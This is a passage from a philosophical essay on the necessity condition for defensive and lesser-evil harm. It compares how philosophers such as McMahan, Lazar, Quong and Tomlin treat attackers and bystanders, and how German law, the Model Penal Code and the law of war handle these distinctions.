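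This verdict depends on how much weight each death gets, as some rough arithmetic shows. An extra 1 per cent chance of saving 100 people is worth one life on average. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker's death counts 0.3 times as much as a life saved and a bystander's death counts three times as much. Killing the ten attackers then inflicts 3 units of weighted harm, and the other option inflicts 6.3. The second option fails because it adds 3.3 units of harm to save one more expected life. But if an attacker's death counted for more than about 0.56, sparing nine attackers would be enough to make the second option better. McMahan's verdict seems right if the ten attackers are would-be murderers, but it would be much less obvious if each of them were barely responsible for the threat.

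McMahan concludes that the necessary option is the one with the morally best trade-off between the harm it prevents and the harm it causes, given the chances of success. He calls this the trade-off interpretation. He had earlier proposed it as an addition to the traditional rule, but now thinks it should replace that rule. He also needs a way to find the best trade-off, since a liability justification does not always take priority over a lesser-evil one, as his case of the bruised bystander suggests.

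### Treating the less harmful option as the default

McMahan turns the question into one about proportionality. Suppose a victim can either kill a would-be murderer and escape unhurt, or disable him harmlessly and suffer a painful bruise. She doesn't have to let him kill her, so we set that option aside. We then treat the less harmful option, disabling him, as the default that will happen unless she kills him. Compared with that default, killing him would only prevent a bruise. Killing even a would-be murderer to prevent a bruise is disproportionate, so killing him is unnecessary.

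The answer may change if disabling the attacker would still leave him able to break both her legs. It then depends on whether she may prevent two broken legs by killing someone who is trying to murder her. If she may, killing him is necessary. McMahan thinks she may also spare him and suffer the broken legs, but he suspects that a third party with a duty to defend her may not make that choice for her, at least if the third party would fare the same either way.

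The method works for bystanders too. McMahan suggests that the default might be the option that does the least harm to people who are not liable to it. In the third counterexample, that option is killing the ten attackers. Killing two bystanders would raise the chance of saving 100 people from 99 to 100 per cent. Saving 100 people might justify two deaths, but this gain, worth about one life, does not.

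Defenders of a harmful plan will naturally want to cite everything it achieves, but under this method, if a safer plan would achieve 99 per cent of the benefit, only the remaining 1 per cent can justify the extra harm. Deciding whether it does still takes judgment. Someone who doesn't know whether preventing two broken legs justifies a killing won't learn it from the method.

### A worked example

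Suppose a threat would cause 1,000 units of harm. Option 1 has a 90 per cent chance of averting it and inflicts 60 units on someone. Option 2 has an 88 per cent chance and inflicts 10 units on the same person. On average, option 1 averts 900 units and option 2 averts 880, so option 1 averts 20 more units. It also inflicts 50 more units, before weighting. The weights in the table are again only illustrative.

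| | Victim is an attacker (weight 0.3) | Victim is a bystander (weight 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted harm of option 1 | 18 | 180 |
| Weighted harm of option 2 | 3 | 30 |
| Extra weighted harm of option 1 | 15 | 150 |
| Extra benefit of option 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Does option 1 pass? | Yes | No |
| Extra chance of success needed | 1.5 percentage points | 15 percentage points |

The two extra percentage points are just enough to justify option 1 when the person harmed is an attacker, but far from enough when that person is a bystander. Option 1 is still proportionate in the bystander's case, since it averts 900 units of harm and causes 180 units of weighted harm. Someone who compared it only with doing nothing would find it clearly justified. But it would be justified over option 2 only if option 2's chance of success were 75 per cent or lower.

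Option 1 would fail here even if the harm to the bystander counted at face value, because the break-even weight is 20 divided by 50, or 0.4. It is justified in the attacker's case because the attacker's liability discounts the harm. The additional weight for bystanders would change the result if option 2 were less reliable. If option 2 had an 80 per cent chance of success, the extra benefit of option 1 would be 100 units, which would justify the extra harm at its face value of 50 but not at the bystander's weight, which raises it to 150.

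Doubt about who is liable also has a large effect. Lazar argues that the harm we inflict should count for more if the target might not be liable, and averting the threat should count for less if the threat might be justified. If we average the weights in the table, a 4 per cent chance that the apparent attacker is a bystander is enough to make option 1 fail. Lazar thinks this is a serious problem for applying the standards of individual self-defence to war, because soldiers seldom know how responsible their targets are. Those standards would make killing in war much harder to justify than most people believe it is.

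### Whether the threshold applies to the extra harm

The threshold from the previous section limits when an agent may harm a bystander rather than do nothing. It is less clear whether it also applies to a choice between two harmful options. Suppose a flood threatens 104 people. Opening one sluice gate will save 100 of them but drown a camper downstream. Opening a second gate as well will save the remaining four but drown another camper. Suppose also that the threshold is five people saved for each bystander killed.

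Both plans easily meet this ratio compared with doing nothing. Opening one gate saves 100 people for one death, and opening both saves 52 people for each death. But opening the second gate saves only four more people and causes one more death. If those four lives and that extra death must meet the ratio on their own, the operator may open only the first gate. If they need not, and the operator compares only the results, opening both gates is better because it saves a net 102 lives instead of 99.

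A good reason to apply the ratio is that the second camper has the same right as the first, and the other 100 people can be saved without killing the second camper. Suppose the operator opens the first gate at noon and considers the second at one o'clock. The choice is then between killing one person and letting four die, and the ratio favours the camper. It would be strange if the operator could avoid this result by opening both gates at noon.

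*How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)* (Johnson 2019) offers some support for this side. Johnson argues that the constraint against killing still applies once the stakes reach the threshold, even though an agent may then infringe it. This explains why someone who kills one person to save 10,001 should not feel the uncomplicated pride of a rich donor who saves 10,000 by writing a cheque. The killer did the right thing, but should feel a kind of remorse for compromising the victim's dignity. Johnson is answering Alexander's charge that threshold deontologists treat people as "expendable resources" once the threshold is reached. An operator could feel this remorse and still open the second gate, so Johnson's view doesn't settle the matter. But if the constraint still protects the second camper, we need to explain why four lives are enough to override it here when they would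 not be enough anywhere else.

The case against applying the ratio depends on a different idea of what a threshold is. Alexander describes threshold deontology as the view that consequentialist principles override deontological ones once enough lives are at risk. On this view, the flood has already put enough lives at risk, so the operator should now do whatever saves the most people. The last four could add that the operator is going to kill someone in any case, and ask why they must die to keep the number of killings at one. But this reasoning has no natural stopping point. If a third gate would drown another camper to save two more people, the operator should open it as well, along with every further gate that saves more people than it kills. Someone who thinks the campers have rights will find it hard to accept that a large enough flood suspends all of those rights.

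A better objection comes from cases in which the two plans kill different people. Suppose the operator can open only one gate. The north gate will drown Ann and save 100 people, and the south gate will drown Bob and Carl and save all 104. The argument about noon and one o'clock doesn't apply here, because neither Bob nor Carl is the extra victim whose death saves only four, and the operator can't open one gate and then reconsider. One more death still saves only four more people, but this comparison relies on adding up the deaths under each plan, not on any one person's complaint. Lesser-evil justifications already involve adding harms together, so I think applying the ratio is reasonable here too, though less obviously so than in the original case.

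Another approach, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists, gives extra weight to harms that the agent causes. If each death the operator causes counts as five, opening one gate scores 100 − 5 = 95 and opening both scores 104 − 10 = 94. This agrees with applying the ratio to the last four lives, and it always will. With G for the good achieved, H for the harm to bystanders and k for the ratio, the condition that the second plan scores at least as well as the first is

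G₂ − kH₂ ≥ G₁ − kH₁,

which is the same as

G₂ − G₁ ≥ k(H₂ − H₁).

Lazar's definition therefore gives the same answer if a bystander's weight equals the ratio. The second gate fails with a weight of five but passes with the table's weight of three, because four lives outweigh three units of harm. A heavier weight for bystanders in effect already applies a ratio to the extra harm, so adding a separate ratio would count the same protection twice. With a weight of three and a ratio of five, for example, the second gate would have to save fifteen people.

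McMahan's default method also seems to favour applying the threshold. If opening the first gate is the default, we have to ask whether drowning the second camper would be proportionate to saving four people. For McMahan, harm to someone who is not liable is proportionate only if it prevents substantially greater harm. Whether four lives are substantially more than one is debatable, but opening the second gate would not be justified merely because it saves more people than it kills.

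### Comparing more than two options

Real choices usually involve more options, and philosophers disagree about which ones a necessity test should compare. McMahan restricts necessity to different ways of achieving the same end. Suppose a state can afford either a war that will save 10,000 people from being killed or a programme that will save 100,000 from a fatal disease. McMahan thinks the war may well be wrong because the programme would save more people, but he treats this objection as separate from necessity. Oberman would count it as a failure of necessity. Someone deciding what to do has to consider the programme on either view, so the classification makes little difference to them.

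Once the list of options is settled, Lazar compares every pair. If A is doing nothing and B, C and D are harmful options, there are six pairs. Three of them compare a harmful option with doing nothing, and these comparisons determine whether each harmful option is proportionate. A harmful option that passes all its comparisons must therefore be proportionate, but a proportionate option can still fail when compared with another harmful option.

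The exception is a case in which the defender has no proportionate option. Lazar imagines a defender whose foot is on a pressure pad while an attacker is about to break his wrist. If the defender keeps his foot still, a dart will kill the attacker. If he lifts it, a different dart will put the attacker in hospital for a year. Lifting his foot is less harmful and protects him just as well, so it satisfies necessity. But a year in hospital is disproportionate to a broken wrist. Lazar thinks the defender should lift his foot because that is the lesser wrong, not because self-defence justifies it.

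Lazar suggests that any lesser-evil justification must satisfy his definition, and that perhaps satisfying it is enough. The heavy weight on harm to bystanders would then be the main limit on such justifications. He expects them to succeed only where the harm to bystanders is very slight and the harm averted is very serious. Rodin instead compares lesser-evil justifications with proportionality. The disagreement matters less if an agent has to compare every pair of options, since doing nothing is normally one of them.

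McMahan proposes a shorter procedure. The agent starts with the least harmful option as the default and considers the others one at a time. The agent rejects an option if choosing it over the default would be disproportionate. If an option is morally better than the default, it becomes the new default. The option that remains at the end is the best one.

McMahan himself raises a powerful objection to this. Option A may be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C, because something may matter when comparing A with C that did not matter in the other two comparisons. If C is better than A, an agent who rejected C because it was worse than B, and then chose A, has made a mistake. McMahan credits the general problem to the philosopher Larry Temkin.

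The flood can illustrate this if we replace the ratio with a fixed threshold. Suppose an option that kills more people than another must save at least four more lives on balance, and a third gate would drown a third camper to save four more people. Opening two gates instead of one gains three lives on balance, as does opening three instead of two, and neither gain is enough. But opening three gates instead of one saves eight more people and kills two more, a gain of six, which is enough. So one gate beats two, two beat three, and three beat one. An operator who follows McMahan's procedure, with one gate as the first default, will end up opening two gates or three, depending on the order of the comparisons. If the operator considers two gates first, one gate remains the default, and three gates then replace it. If the operator considers three gates first, three becomes the default, and two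 gates then replace it.

This cannot happen with a fixed ratio of five to one, because each plan has a single score, G − 5H, and the plan with the highest score wins every comparison. But if a bystander's injury counts for more in one comparison than in another, the circle can return. McMahan thinks the difficulty is quite general and may affect any method of finding the best defensive option. Checking every pair, as Lazar does, would at least reveal the circle, but the operator still would not know how many gates to open.

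## Whether bystanders have a stricter test or only a heavier weight

So far, these comparisons have treated attackers and bystanders differently only in how much their injuries count. One view, which we can call the weighting view, is that there is no other difference. The same necessity test applies to both, and bystanders get more protection because harm to them counts for more. On a two-test view, unnecessary harm to a bystander is wrong for a different reason than unnecessary harm to an attacker, so different rules may apply.

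Someone who takes the weighting view can judge a case by listing the options, weighting the harms and comparing the results. A two-test view may also require asking how much a defender must give up to avoid the harm, whether a chance to help other people counts as an alternative, and whether it matters if the defender got rid of a safer option earlier. If the answers differ for attackers and bystanders, knowing the weights is not enough to judge the case.

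### Whether harm should go to liable people first

The simplest two-test view is a priority rule that forbids harming a bystander while some proportionate option would harm only liable people. McMahan's case Kill or Bruise is a counterexample. Victim must choose between killing a murderous attacker and painfully bruising a bystander. Under the priority rule, Victim must kill the attacker, but McMahan thinks she clearly should cause the bruise. Tomlin (2020), in *Distributive Justice for Aggressors*, reaches the same verdict about a defender who must either kill an attacker or scratch a bystander.

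The weighting view explains this easily. Suppose death is a thousand times as bad as a bruise, and the attacker's death gets 0.3 times its normal weight. The bystander's bruise would then need more than 300 times its normal weight for killing the attacker to be the better option.

A defender of priority could reply that the bystander has a duty to put up with a bruise to save a life. Some philosophers call a person liable to any harm that they have a duty to bear, whatever the source of the duty. The bystander would then be liable too, and the case would not be a counterexample. But the rule would no longer separate attackers from bystanders, which was its purpose.

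McMahan suggests that there may be no liability justification for killing the attacker in the first place. This follows if bruising the bystander is the morally better option and nobody can be liable to unnecessary harm. Victim then can't determine what the attacker is liable to before considering the bystander, because the attacker's liability depends partly on what Victim could do to the bystander instead.

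Tomlin considers a subtler way to divide the test. "Narrow" necessity would limit what an attacker is liable to, and would exclude any alternative that harms a third party. "Wide" necessity would then be used to choose among all the options. Tomlin points out that this division has an odd result. A defender who kills an attacker when she could have run away wrongs him. If running away would slightly hurt a bystander, she must still run, but killing the attacker would no longer wrong him, because narrow necessity excludes her only alternative. It is hard to see why a slight injury to a bystander should remove the attacker's complaint.

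### Whether unnecessary harm wrongs an attacker

In Jump, the case of the gunman at the cliff edge, internalists think Victim wrongs the gunman if she shoots him when she could use her parachute instead. Externalists think she acts wrongly but does not wrong him.

McMahan defends internalism with another shooting case. An attacker rushes at Victim with a meat cleaver. She can shoot him through one leg or wait a moment so that her only bullet passes through both. Either shot will stop him. If she had two bullets and fired the second into his other leg after the first had disabled him, she would clearly wrong him. McMahan sees no important difference between injuring the second leg with another bullet and injuring it with the same one.

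The main objection is that internalism seems to let attackers fight back. If the gunman is not liable to be shot, Victim is threatening him with an injustice, and he could apparently kill her in self-defence. McMahan replies that the gunman may use only limited force, such as injuring her hand to knock the gun away, because he is more responsible than she is for someone having to suffer harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions this reply. Victim could have jumped, so her choice makes harm unavoidable. The gunman is more to blame for what he tried to do, but that does not make him more responsible for the threat he now faces from her.

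Internalists can also say that unnecessary harm wrongs some attackers more than others. If someone attacks Victim only because a third person secretly drugged the attacker, McMahan thinks that killing him unnecessarily would wrong him more than it would wrong a murderer. This fits well with the weighting view, since murderers, innocent attackers and bystanders would all have a complaint against unnecessary harm, with murderers having the weakest and bystanders the strongest.

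McMahan is less confident about unnecessary harm that still achieves something. Suppose a slightly careless person is about to paralyse Victim. Killing him would certainly save her, while a harmless method has a 99.9 per cent chance of success. McMahan thinks killing him to eliminate the remaining 0.1 per cent risk is wrong. He considers whether the careless person might still be liable to be killed, since his death would serve a purpose, but on balance doubts it.

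Internalists and externalists disagree about how much protection an attacker has lost, but this dispute does not arise for a bystander, who has lost none. Even necessary harm infringes a bystander's right, and unnecessary harm violates it because it has no lesser-evil justification. A bystander can therefore complain of unnecessary harm whichever side is correct about attackers.

That difference between the two kinds of case mainly affects who may complain, fight back or claim compensation. *Necessity and Other-Defence* points out that both internalists and externalists forbid unnecessary harm, so the difference does not show that a defender should choose differently.

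### Whether attackers keep only a right to be rescued

In 2012, Joanna Firth and Jonathan Quong proposed a position between internalism and externalism. They think an attacker forfeits the usual right against harm but keeps a humanitarian right not to suffer serious harm that others can prevent or avoid with little sacrifice. This right depends on urgent need, and not even a murderer can forfeit it. In Jump, Victim could use the parachute with little sacrifice, so she violates the gunman's humanitarian right by shooting him.

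Quong later developed this into what he calls the rescue account of necessity. Joseph and Pummer illustrate it in *Rescue and Necessity* (2023) with a defender who has two grenades. The large one would blow off an attacker's arms and legs, and the small one only his left arm. Either would stop him. Quong thinks that if she uses the large grenade, she fails to rescue three of his limbs when she could have done so without sacrificing anything. She would fail in the same duty if he tripped onto a trolley track and she left him there.

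If Quong is right, there is a good case for a two-test view. Attackers would have a claim only to help that is easy to give, so a defender would never have to bear more than a moderate burden to spare one. Bystanders would then seem to have much better protection, since they keep their full right not to be harmed. The weighting view has no such cap, because the burden a defender must accept keeps rising with the harm to the attacker.

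Joseph and Pummer argue that attackers keep more than a right to be rescued. In one of their cases, Albert is trying to kill you, while a trolley is about to sever Betty's right arm and both her legs. One button will stop Albert by severing his left arm. A second will stop him by severing all four of his limbs, and will separately move Betty out of the trolley's way. On the rescue account, Albert and Betty each have a claim to the rescue of three limbs, so you may press either button, or perhaps should toss a coin. But pressing the second button seems plainly wrong, and Joseph and Pummer think it would be wrong even if it saved four of Betty's limbs.

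They also consider distance. Some philosophers think we have stronger duties to rescue people nearby. If sparing an attacker is just a way of rescuing him, then a defender should have more freedom to harm a distant attacker unnecessarily than a nearby one, which is very hard to believe.

Their explanation of the button case is that people forfeit rights only against harm that prevents threats they are responsible for or intend. Albert is not responsible for the trolley and does not want it to hit Betty.

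The case also causes trouble for a simple version of the weighting view. If each limb counts as one unit and Albert's weight is 0.3, the second button adds 0.9 units of weighted harm and saves three units, so it should be the better choice. To avoid this result, the weight has to depend on which threat the harm averts. Harm to Albert would count at 0.3 when it stops his own attack, but at a bystander's weight when it protects Betty from the trolley. If that weight is 3, the extra harm comes to nine units, and the second button is no longer the better choice. This correction seems sensible, since Albert is a bystander to the trolley.

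Fabre (2021), in *Harming, Rescuing and the Necessity Constraint on Defensive Force*, objects that Quong confuses harming with failing to rescue. If Betty could walk away from Albert's attack but kills him, describing this as a failure to rescue him is strained. Quong's account also seems inconsistent, because on it Albert has forfeited his right that Betty not kill him but still has a right to be rescued. If rescuing him simply means not killing him, these are the same right.

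Quong answers that a duty to protect someone can give rise to a duty not to harm them, as a bodyguard's does. Fabre replies that the bodyguard's contract creates two duties, a duty to protect the client and a duty not to harm the client that is stricter than a stranger's. The bodyguards who killed Indira Gandhi breached both. Fabre also doubts that a defender must bear as much cost for an attacker as a rescuer must bear for an ordinary person in need. If someone ignores warnings and swims in a stormy sea, a rescuer may choose a method that is slightly worse for the swimmer but easier for herself. Attempting murder should surely reduce what an attacker can demand of a defender at least as much as swimming recklessly reduces what a swimmer can demand of a rescuer.

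These objections seem strong enough to rule out the rescue account as a complete explanation of necessity. *The Demands of Necessity* (2023), by David Clark, is another critical response to Firth and Quong, and *Firth and Quong on Liability to Defensive Harm* rejects their distinction between an attacker's two rights as spurious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions an alternative that bases necessity on duties to bear costs. If we extended this idea to bystanders, we could ask how much each person, attacker or bystander, has a duty to bear for the sake of a given benefit. An attacker would usually have to bear a lot and a bystander very little, which is close to the weighting view.

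### Necessity as a precaution

In *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition*, Steinhoff (2015) separates attackers from bystanders more sharply. He thinks that innocent aggressors forfeit their rights only against necessary defence, while culpable aggressors also forfeit some rights against unnecessary defence, since someone using unnecessary violence can hardly complain about it.

Steinhoff still thinks that a defender may not use unnecessary force on a culpable aggressor, because an act can be unjustified even if it violates nobody's rights. Suppose the owner of a pharmacy has told Pauline that she may smash his window whenever she likes, but she knows that his insane brother will kill 100 people if she does. She would not wrong the owner by smashing it, but she still shouldn't. Steinhoff thinks that defenders must avoid unnecessary force because they have a duty to take fair precautions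 against violating the rights of innocent people, so the necessity condition has nothing to do with the culpable aggressor's rights.

Steinhoff's explanation makes sense where a defender may be mistaken about who is attacking, or where a stray bullet could hit someone else. It is less convincing where the defender knows that the attacker is a murderer and that nobody else is nearby. Most people would still think it wrong to shoot him through both legs if shooting him through one would stop him. Steinhoff could say that defenders should follow a cautious rule even then, but this seems a roundabout explanation of why the second wound is wrong.

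Even if Steinhoff is right, the line between the two standards separates culpable aggressors from everyone else, not liable people from bystanders. On McMahan's account, the conscientious driver is liable but not culpable. Steinhoff would give such a person, like a bystander, a right against unnecessary harm.

### Options that save other people

In Trolley Choice, Frowe's case of the two runaway trolleys, Engineer must not kill the workman to save one group of five when he could harmlessly save the other. Killing the workman is necessary to save that particular group, but not to save five people.

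The verdict is less clear if the person killed is an attacker. Suppose Defender has time to save Alice or Vicky, but not both. Saving Alice requires killing her attacker, while Vicky's attacker can be scared off with a loud noise. Oberman thinks that killing Alice's attacker is unnecessary because Defender could save Vicky instead. *Necessity and Other-Defence* disagrees about a similar case, in which one rescue requires killing an attacker and the other requires only breaking an attacker's finger. It argues that the rescuer may toss a coin, because giving each innocent victim an equal chance matters more than minimising harm to people who are liable.

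That argument depends on the attackers' liability. It would presumably be much weaker if saving Alice meant killing a bystander, who has as strong a claim to live as she does and is in no danger until the rescuer acts. Someone could therefore permit the coin toss between Alice and Vicky but forbid it in Trolley Choice. Opportunities to save other people would then count as alternatives to harming a bystander but not to harming an attacker.

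A heavier weight alone doesn't have this effect. If the alternatives include Vicky's rescue, killing Alice's attacker fails at any weight above zero, because it adds harm and saves no additional life. The weight matters when the harmless option does slightly less good. Suppose Engineer could save only four people on the second trolley. Killing the workman would save one more life but add three units of weighted harm, so it would fail. If the person on the side track were instead the would-be murderer who had set the first trolley going, his death would add only 0.3 units, so killing him would pass.

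Tomlin is inclined to limit which alternatives a necessity test compares, at least when the people harmed are potentially liable, but cannot find a good principle for doing so. One proposal is to compare only options that save the same people. Suppose an army can liberate a country by entering from the east, killing 1,000 civilians there, or from the west, killing 10,000. Each route spares the civilians whom the other would kill, so the two routes save different people. The proposal would therefore rule out comparing them, although a necessity test should cover this kind of choice.

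Another proposal is to compare options that save at least some of the same people. Tomlin imagines one aggressor who is attacking four victims:

| Option | Victims saved | Harm to the aggressor |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 10 units |
| B | 2 and 3 | 100 units |
| C | 3 and 4 | 1,000 units |

A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A and C save nobody in common. If we compare A with C only because B connects them, then removing B would leave the defender free to choose C. It is absurd for the permissibility of C to depend on whether B is available, since the defender should not choose B anyway. Chains like this could also connect a war with a programme to relieve poverty elsewhere, the kind of comparison that a limited list was supposed to exclude.

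Nobody seems to have solved this problem. But Trolley Choice is a much clearer case than the choice between Alice and Vicky, so there is better reason to include other people's rescue among the alternatives when the harm would fall on a bystander.

### Whether earlier choices count

Suppose Victim can stop a murderous attacker by stunning him with a Taser or by shooting him dead. Victim destroys the Taser, and now only the gun will work. If necessity depends on the options that remain, killing the attacker has become necessary. Many people would doubt that Victim can make the killing necessary by destroying the alternative.

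The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two responses. Daniel Schwartz thinks that killing the attacker is still unnecessary but can be justified as a lesser evil, because excessive defensive harm is less bad than the "wanton" harm the attacker threatens, which achieves nothing valuable. Jonas Haeg (2025) objects that Victim may also kill several murderous attackers after destroying the Taser, even though killing them all would not be the lesser evil.

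Haeg proposes two standards of necessity. The historical standard considers how a defender's past decisions affected her options, while the ahistorical standard considers only the options she has now. Haeg applies the ahistorical standard to culpable threateners and the historical one to those who are not culpable. If a defender destroyed her Taser earlier, that doesn't count against her shooting a murderer. It does make shooting somebody who is making an innocent mistake harder to justify, but doesn't rule it out.

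Fabre reaches a similar result about a defender who goes somewhere she expects to be attacked. Betty goes to a party although she has reliable information that Albert will attack her there and that she will have to kill him to survive. If Albert is simply violent, Fabre thinks Betty does not wrong him by going and then defending herself. But suppose Albert will attack because he mistakes Betty for her identical twin, who has threatened to kill him. If Betty knows this and could stay at home without losing much, Fabre thinks she wrongs Albert by going and killing him.

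Haeg's two standards are about threateners. Earlier choices should presumably count at least as much when the harm falls on a bystander, who is no more culpable than an innocent threatener and threatens nobody. But the agent in a lesser-evil case is often saving other people. Suppose Engineer tore up the empty side track last year to save on maintenance, so that the only way to save five people today is to kill the workman. If Engineer may not divert the trolley, the five will die for a decision they had no part in. It seems better to say that Engineer may divert it but has wronged the workman by removing the safe track. We should probably be stricter if Engineer is the one in danger, or if Engineer removed the track to create an excuse. A similar question arises about AI developers who helped remove safer options.

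The weighting view does not easily account for an agent's earlier choices, because it compares only the options the agent has now. Its supporters could give the workman's death more weight because Engineer removed the safe track, but the weight would then reflect Engineer's conduct as well as the workman's status. A separate rule about past choices would be easier to understand.

### Whether a stricter test counts the same right twice

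A sceptic could object that "stricter necessity" is only wide proportionality under another name. A bystander's right already raises the amount of good needed to justify harming them. If that right also makes the necessity test stricter, the agent seems to be counting it twice.

*Necessity and Other-Defence* contains a case that helps to answer this. Victim is standing on a trapdoor above a crocodile swamp, and Villain is about to open it. Victim can save himself only by pushing Villain away, but Villain will then knock over a bystander, and a crocodile will bite off two of her toes. This is proportionate, since Victim's life is worth much more than two toes. Now suppose a rescuer is ready to push Villain away without hurting the bystander. Victim's plan is still proportionate compared with doing nothing, since it would still save his life and the bystander would lose only two toes. But he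 may not push Villain if he knows that the rescuer will act. A proportionality test that compares the plan only with doing nothing would not explain this, however demanding the test is.

The sceptic could instead judge proportionality by comparing the plan with the best alternative. Tomlin notes that philosophers already disagree about what a state should compare a war with when judging whether it is proportionate. Using the best alternative would make proportionality cover everything that necessity covers, but the agent would still have to make the same comparison, and the bystander's right would count only once in it.

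Tomlin has a separate argument that necessity and proportionality are distinct. Suppose two people independently attack Victim, and stopping either will make the other give up. Attacker 1 is liable to at most 200 units of harm, and 21 would stop him. Attacker 2 is liable to at most 20, and it would take all 20 to stop him. Tomlin would harm Attacker 1, because 21 units is so far below that attacker's limit, even though this does slightly more harm. If that is right, an agent has to know the proportionality limits before comparing the options for necessity, which suggests that the two tests are separate. This argument doesn't extend to bystanders, who are not liable to any harm and so have no such limit, so for them the distinction has to rest on cases like the trapdoor.

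The sceptic is right to reject a stricter test that adds a separate ratio to the heavier weight, because, as in the flood case, this would count the same protection twice. A stricter rule needs some other basis, such as the agent's part in removing a safer option. Without one, someone judging harm to a bystander should use the ordinary comparison with the heavier weight.

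## How the law separates attackers from bystanders

German law has one rule for harming an attacker and another for harming anyone else. Section 32 of the Criminal Code, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's English version, permits any defensive action that is "necessary to avert a present unlawful attack" on oneself or another person. The defender doesn't have to weigh the attacker's loss against the loss the attack would cause. Courts refuse the defence only in extreme cases, such as shooting a thief to save a bag of fruit.

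Section 34 covers other emergencies, including those in which the harm falls on a bystander. The danger must be present, and there must be no other way to avert it. The interest a person protects must also "substantially" outweigh the one they damage. This requirement writes a moral threshold into law but does not put a number on it.

Together, sections 32 and 34 determine whether the workman on the side track may legally fight back. Someone who satisfies section 34 acts lawfully, so their victim cannot rely on section 32, which requires an unlawful attack. But German lawyers generally deny that five lives outweigh one under section 34. On that reading, Engineer acts unlawfully by diverting the trolley, and the workman may defend himself.

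Section 35 excuses people who break the law to save themselves, a relative or someone close to them from a danger to life, limb or liberty. They act unlawfully but "without guilt", unless the law could expect them to accept the danger, for instance because they caused it. Quong's agent-relative permission allows similar partiality, but he thinks the act is permissible, while section 35 only excuses it. Section 35 would not excuse Engineer, who has no tie to the five.

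### Damaging a dangerous thing and damaging someone else's

Germany's Civil Code, which the Federal Ministry of Justice publishes in English, makes a similar distinction for property. Under section 228, someone may damage the thing causing the danger only if the damage is necessary and "not out of proportion to the danger". If the thing has nothing to do with the danger, section 904 requires the threatened loss to be "disproportionately great" compared with the loss to the owner.

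Suppose a storm tears a boat from its mooring, through nobody's fault, and the boat will do €10,000 of damage to a jetty unless someone sinks it. Section 228 would probably permit sinking the boat even if it were worth €12,000. But if the only way to protect the jetty were to push a neighbour's boat into the gap and wreck it, section 904 would not permit this for a boat worth €12,000, though it probably would for one worth €1,000.

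If D is the damage done and A the damage averted, section 228 requires D ≤ c × A, where c can be greater than 1. Section 904 requires A ≥ k × D, where k is well above 1. The Code doesn't give values for c or k. If c were 1.5 and k were 3, someone preventing €10,000 of damage to the jetty could destroy a drifting boat worth up to €15,000, but a neighbour's boat worth only up to about €3,300.

The owner of the drifting boat has done nothing wrong and would not be liable on McMahan's account. Section 228 is closer to Thomson's view that being the source of a threat is enough, though losing a boat is very different from losing one's life. Many German lawyers extend the idea, under the name "defensive necessity", to people who endanger others without attacking them, but disagree about whether it can justify killing.

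Under Section 228, a person who was at fault for the danger may still destroy the thing that poses it but has to pay for it. Similarly, the most plausible verdict on an Engineer who tore up the safe track was that he may divert the trolley but has wronged the workman.

### The American rules

Criminal law in the United States varies by state, but many states have borrowed from the Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962. Its self-defence rule, which appears in Open Casebook's *Model Penal Code section 3.04*, justifies force that a person believes is "immediately necessary" for protection against someone else's unlawful force. Defenders may use deadly force only if they believe it is necessary to prevent death, serious injury, kidnapping or rape, and they must retreat instead if they know they can do so in complete safety, though usually not from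 their own home.

Section 3.02 contains the "choice of evils" defence. Open Textbooks quotes its main condition, that the harm avoided must be "greater than that sought to be prevented by the law" the defendant broke. Victim couldn't use this defence to justify killing Attacker, because one death is not greater than another. She needs section 3.04, which covers only the force she uses against Attacker. If she also carelessly endangers a passerby, section 3.09 allows a prosecutor to charge her with recklessness or negligence towards the passerby.

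Engineer could rely on section 3.02. The Code's official commentary discusses a person who breaches a dike to save a town, knowing that the water will drown the people on a nearby farm. The commentary defends the act on the ground that the law of homicide exists to save lives, and the act saves more than it takes. Section 3.02 requires only that the harm avoided be "greater", so killing one person to save two might qualify. Most philosophers who believe in rights would find that threshold much too low.

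According to *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022), the judge or jury, not the defendant, decides which harm is greater, though the Code leaves open which of the two should decide.

Hawaii's law also distinguishes choice of evils from self-defence by timing. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Choice of evils* statute requires the harm to be imminent. Self-defence has no such requirement there, and the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §703-304* explains that a defender need not wait for an assailant to load his gun. The imminence requirement gives bystanders some protection that giving more weight to their injuries would not, because it rules out early action however much good that action would do.

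### A lesser evil or the least evil

In a 2015 review on Jotwell, the legal scholar Kimberly Ferzan asks whether the law should accept it when a defendant does less harm than they prevent but could have done even less. In one of her examples, a person drives a sick friend to hospital very fast. The friend is ill enough to justify the risk to pedestrians, but calling an ambulance would have put pedestrians in less danger. In another, a trolley is heading for five people, and someone can turn it towards either one stranger or two people he despises. He is willing to save the five only by killing the two.

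The word "necessary" in section 3.02 seems to rule out killing the two. The turner could save the five by killing one person, so the second death achieves nothing, and his unwillingness to kill the stranger does not make that option unavailable. The result is still a little strange, because if he may leave the trolley alone, he may let five people die but may not reduce the number of deaths to two. It is easier to accept once we see that he would be violating the rights of the two people on the side track out of spite, whereas the five have no right that he save them by killing those two.

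Ferzan raises the puzzle while discussing a 2014 chapter by the philosopher Adam Hosein about a bomber pilot whose justified raid will kill civilians. Hosein argues that anyone who intervenes to redistribute harm must do so as justly as possible, and should bear any harm from their own good deeds instead of passing it on to others. He also thinks people become liable when they infringe a right, even with justification. The civilians are not permitted to stop the raid, but if they had a shield that would deflect debris into the plane after the bomb had dropped, they could use it.

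Ferzan thinks this reasoning would allow the two people on the side track to shoot the turner so that his body fell on the levers and sent the trolley towards the one person. Ferzan suspects a simpler explanation, that killing the two was never justified. That seems right, and it would let McMahan call the turner liable while still denying that justified people are liable. It doesn't help with the pilot, who may have chosen the least harmful raid available, so Hosein's claim about the civilians needs a separate defence.

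### Civilians in war

The law of war does sometimes require the least evil. When a commander can choose between targets that offer a similar military advantage, Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires the commander to attack the one expected to endanger civilians and their property least. If bombing either of two bridges would delay an enemy column for a day, but one stands beside a block of flats, the commander must bomb the other. In *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, Lazar treats this as a necessity rule that counts only civilian victims.

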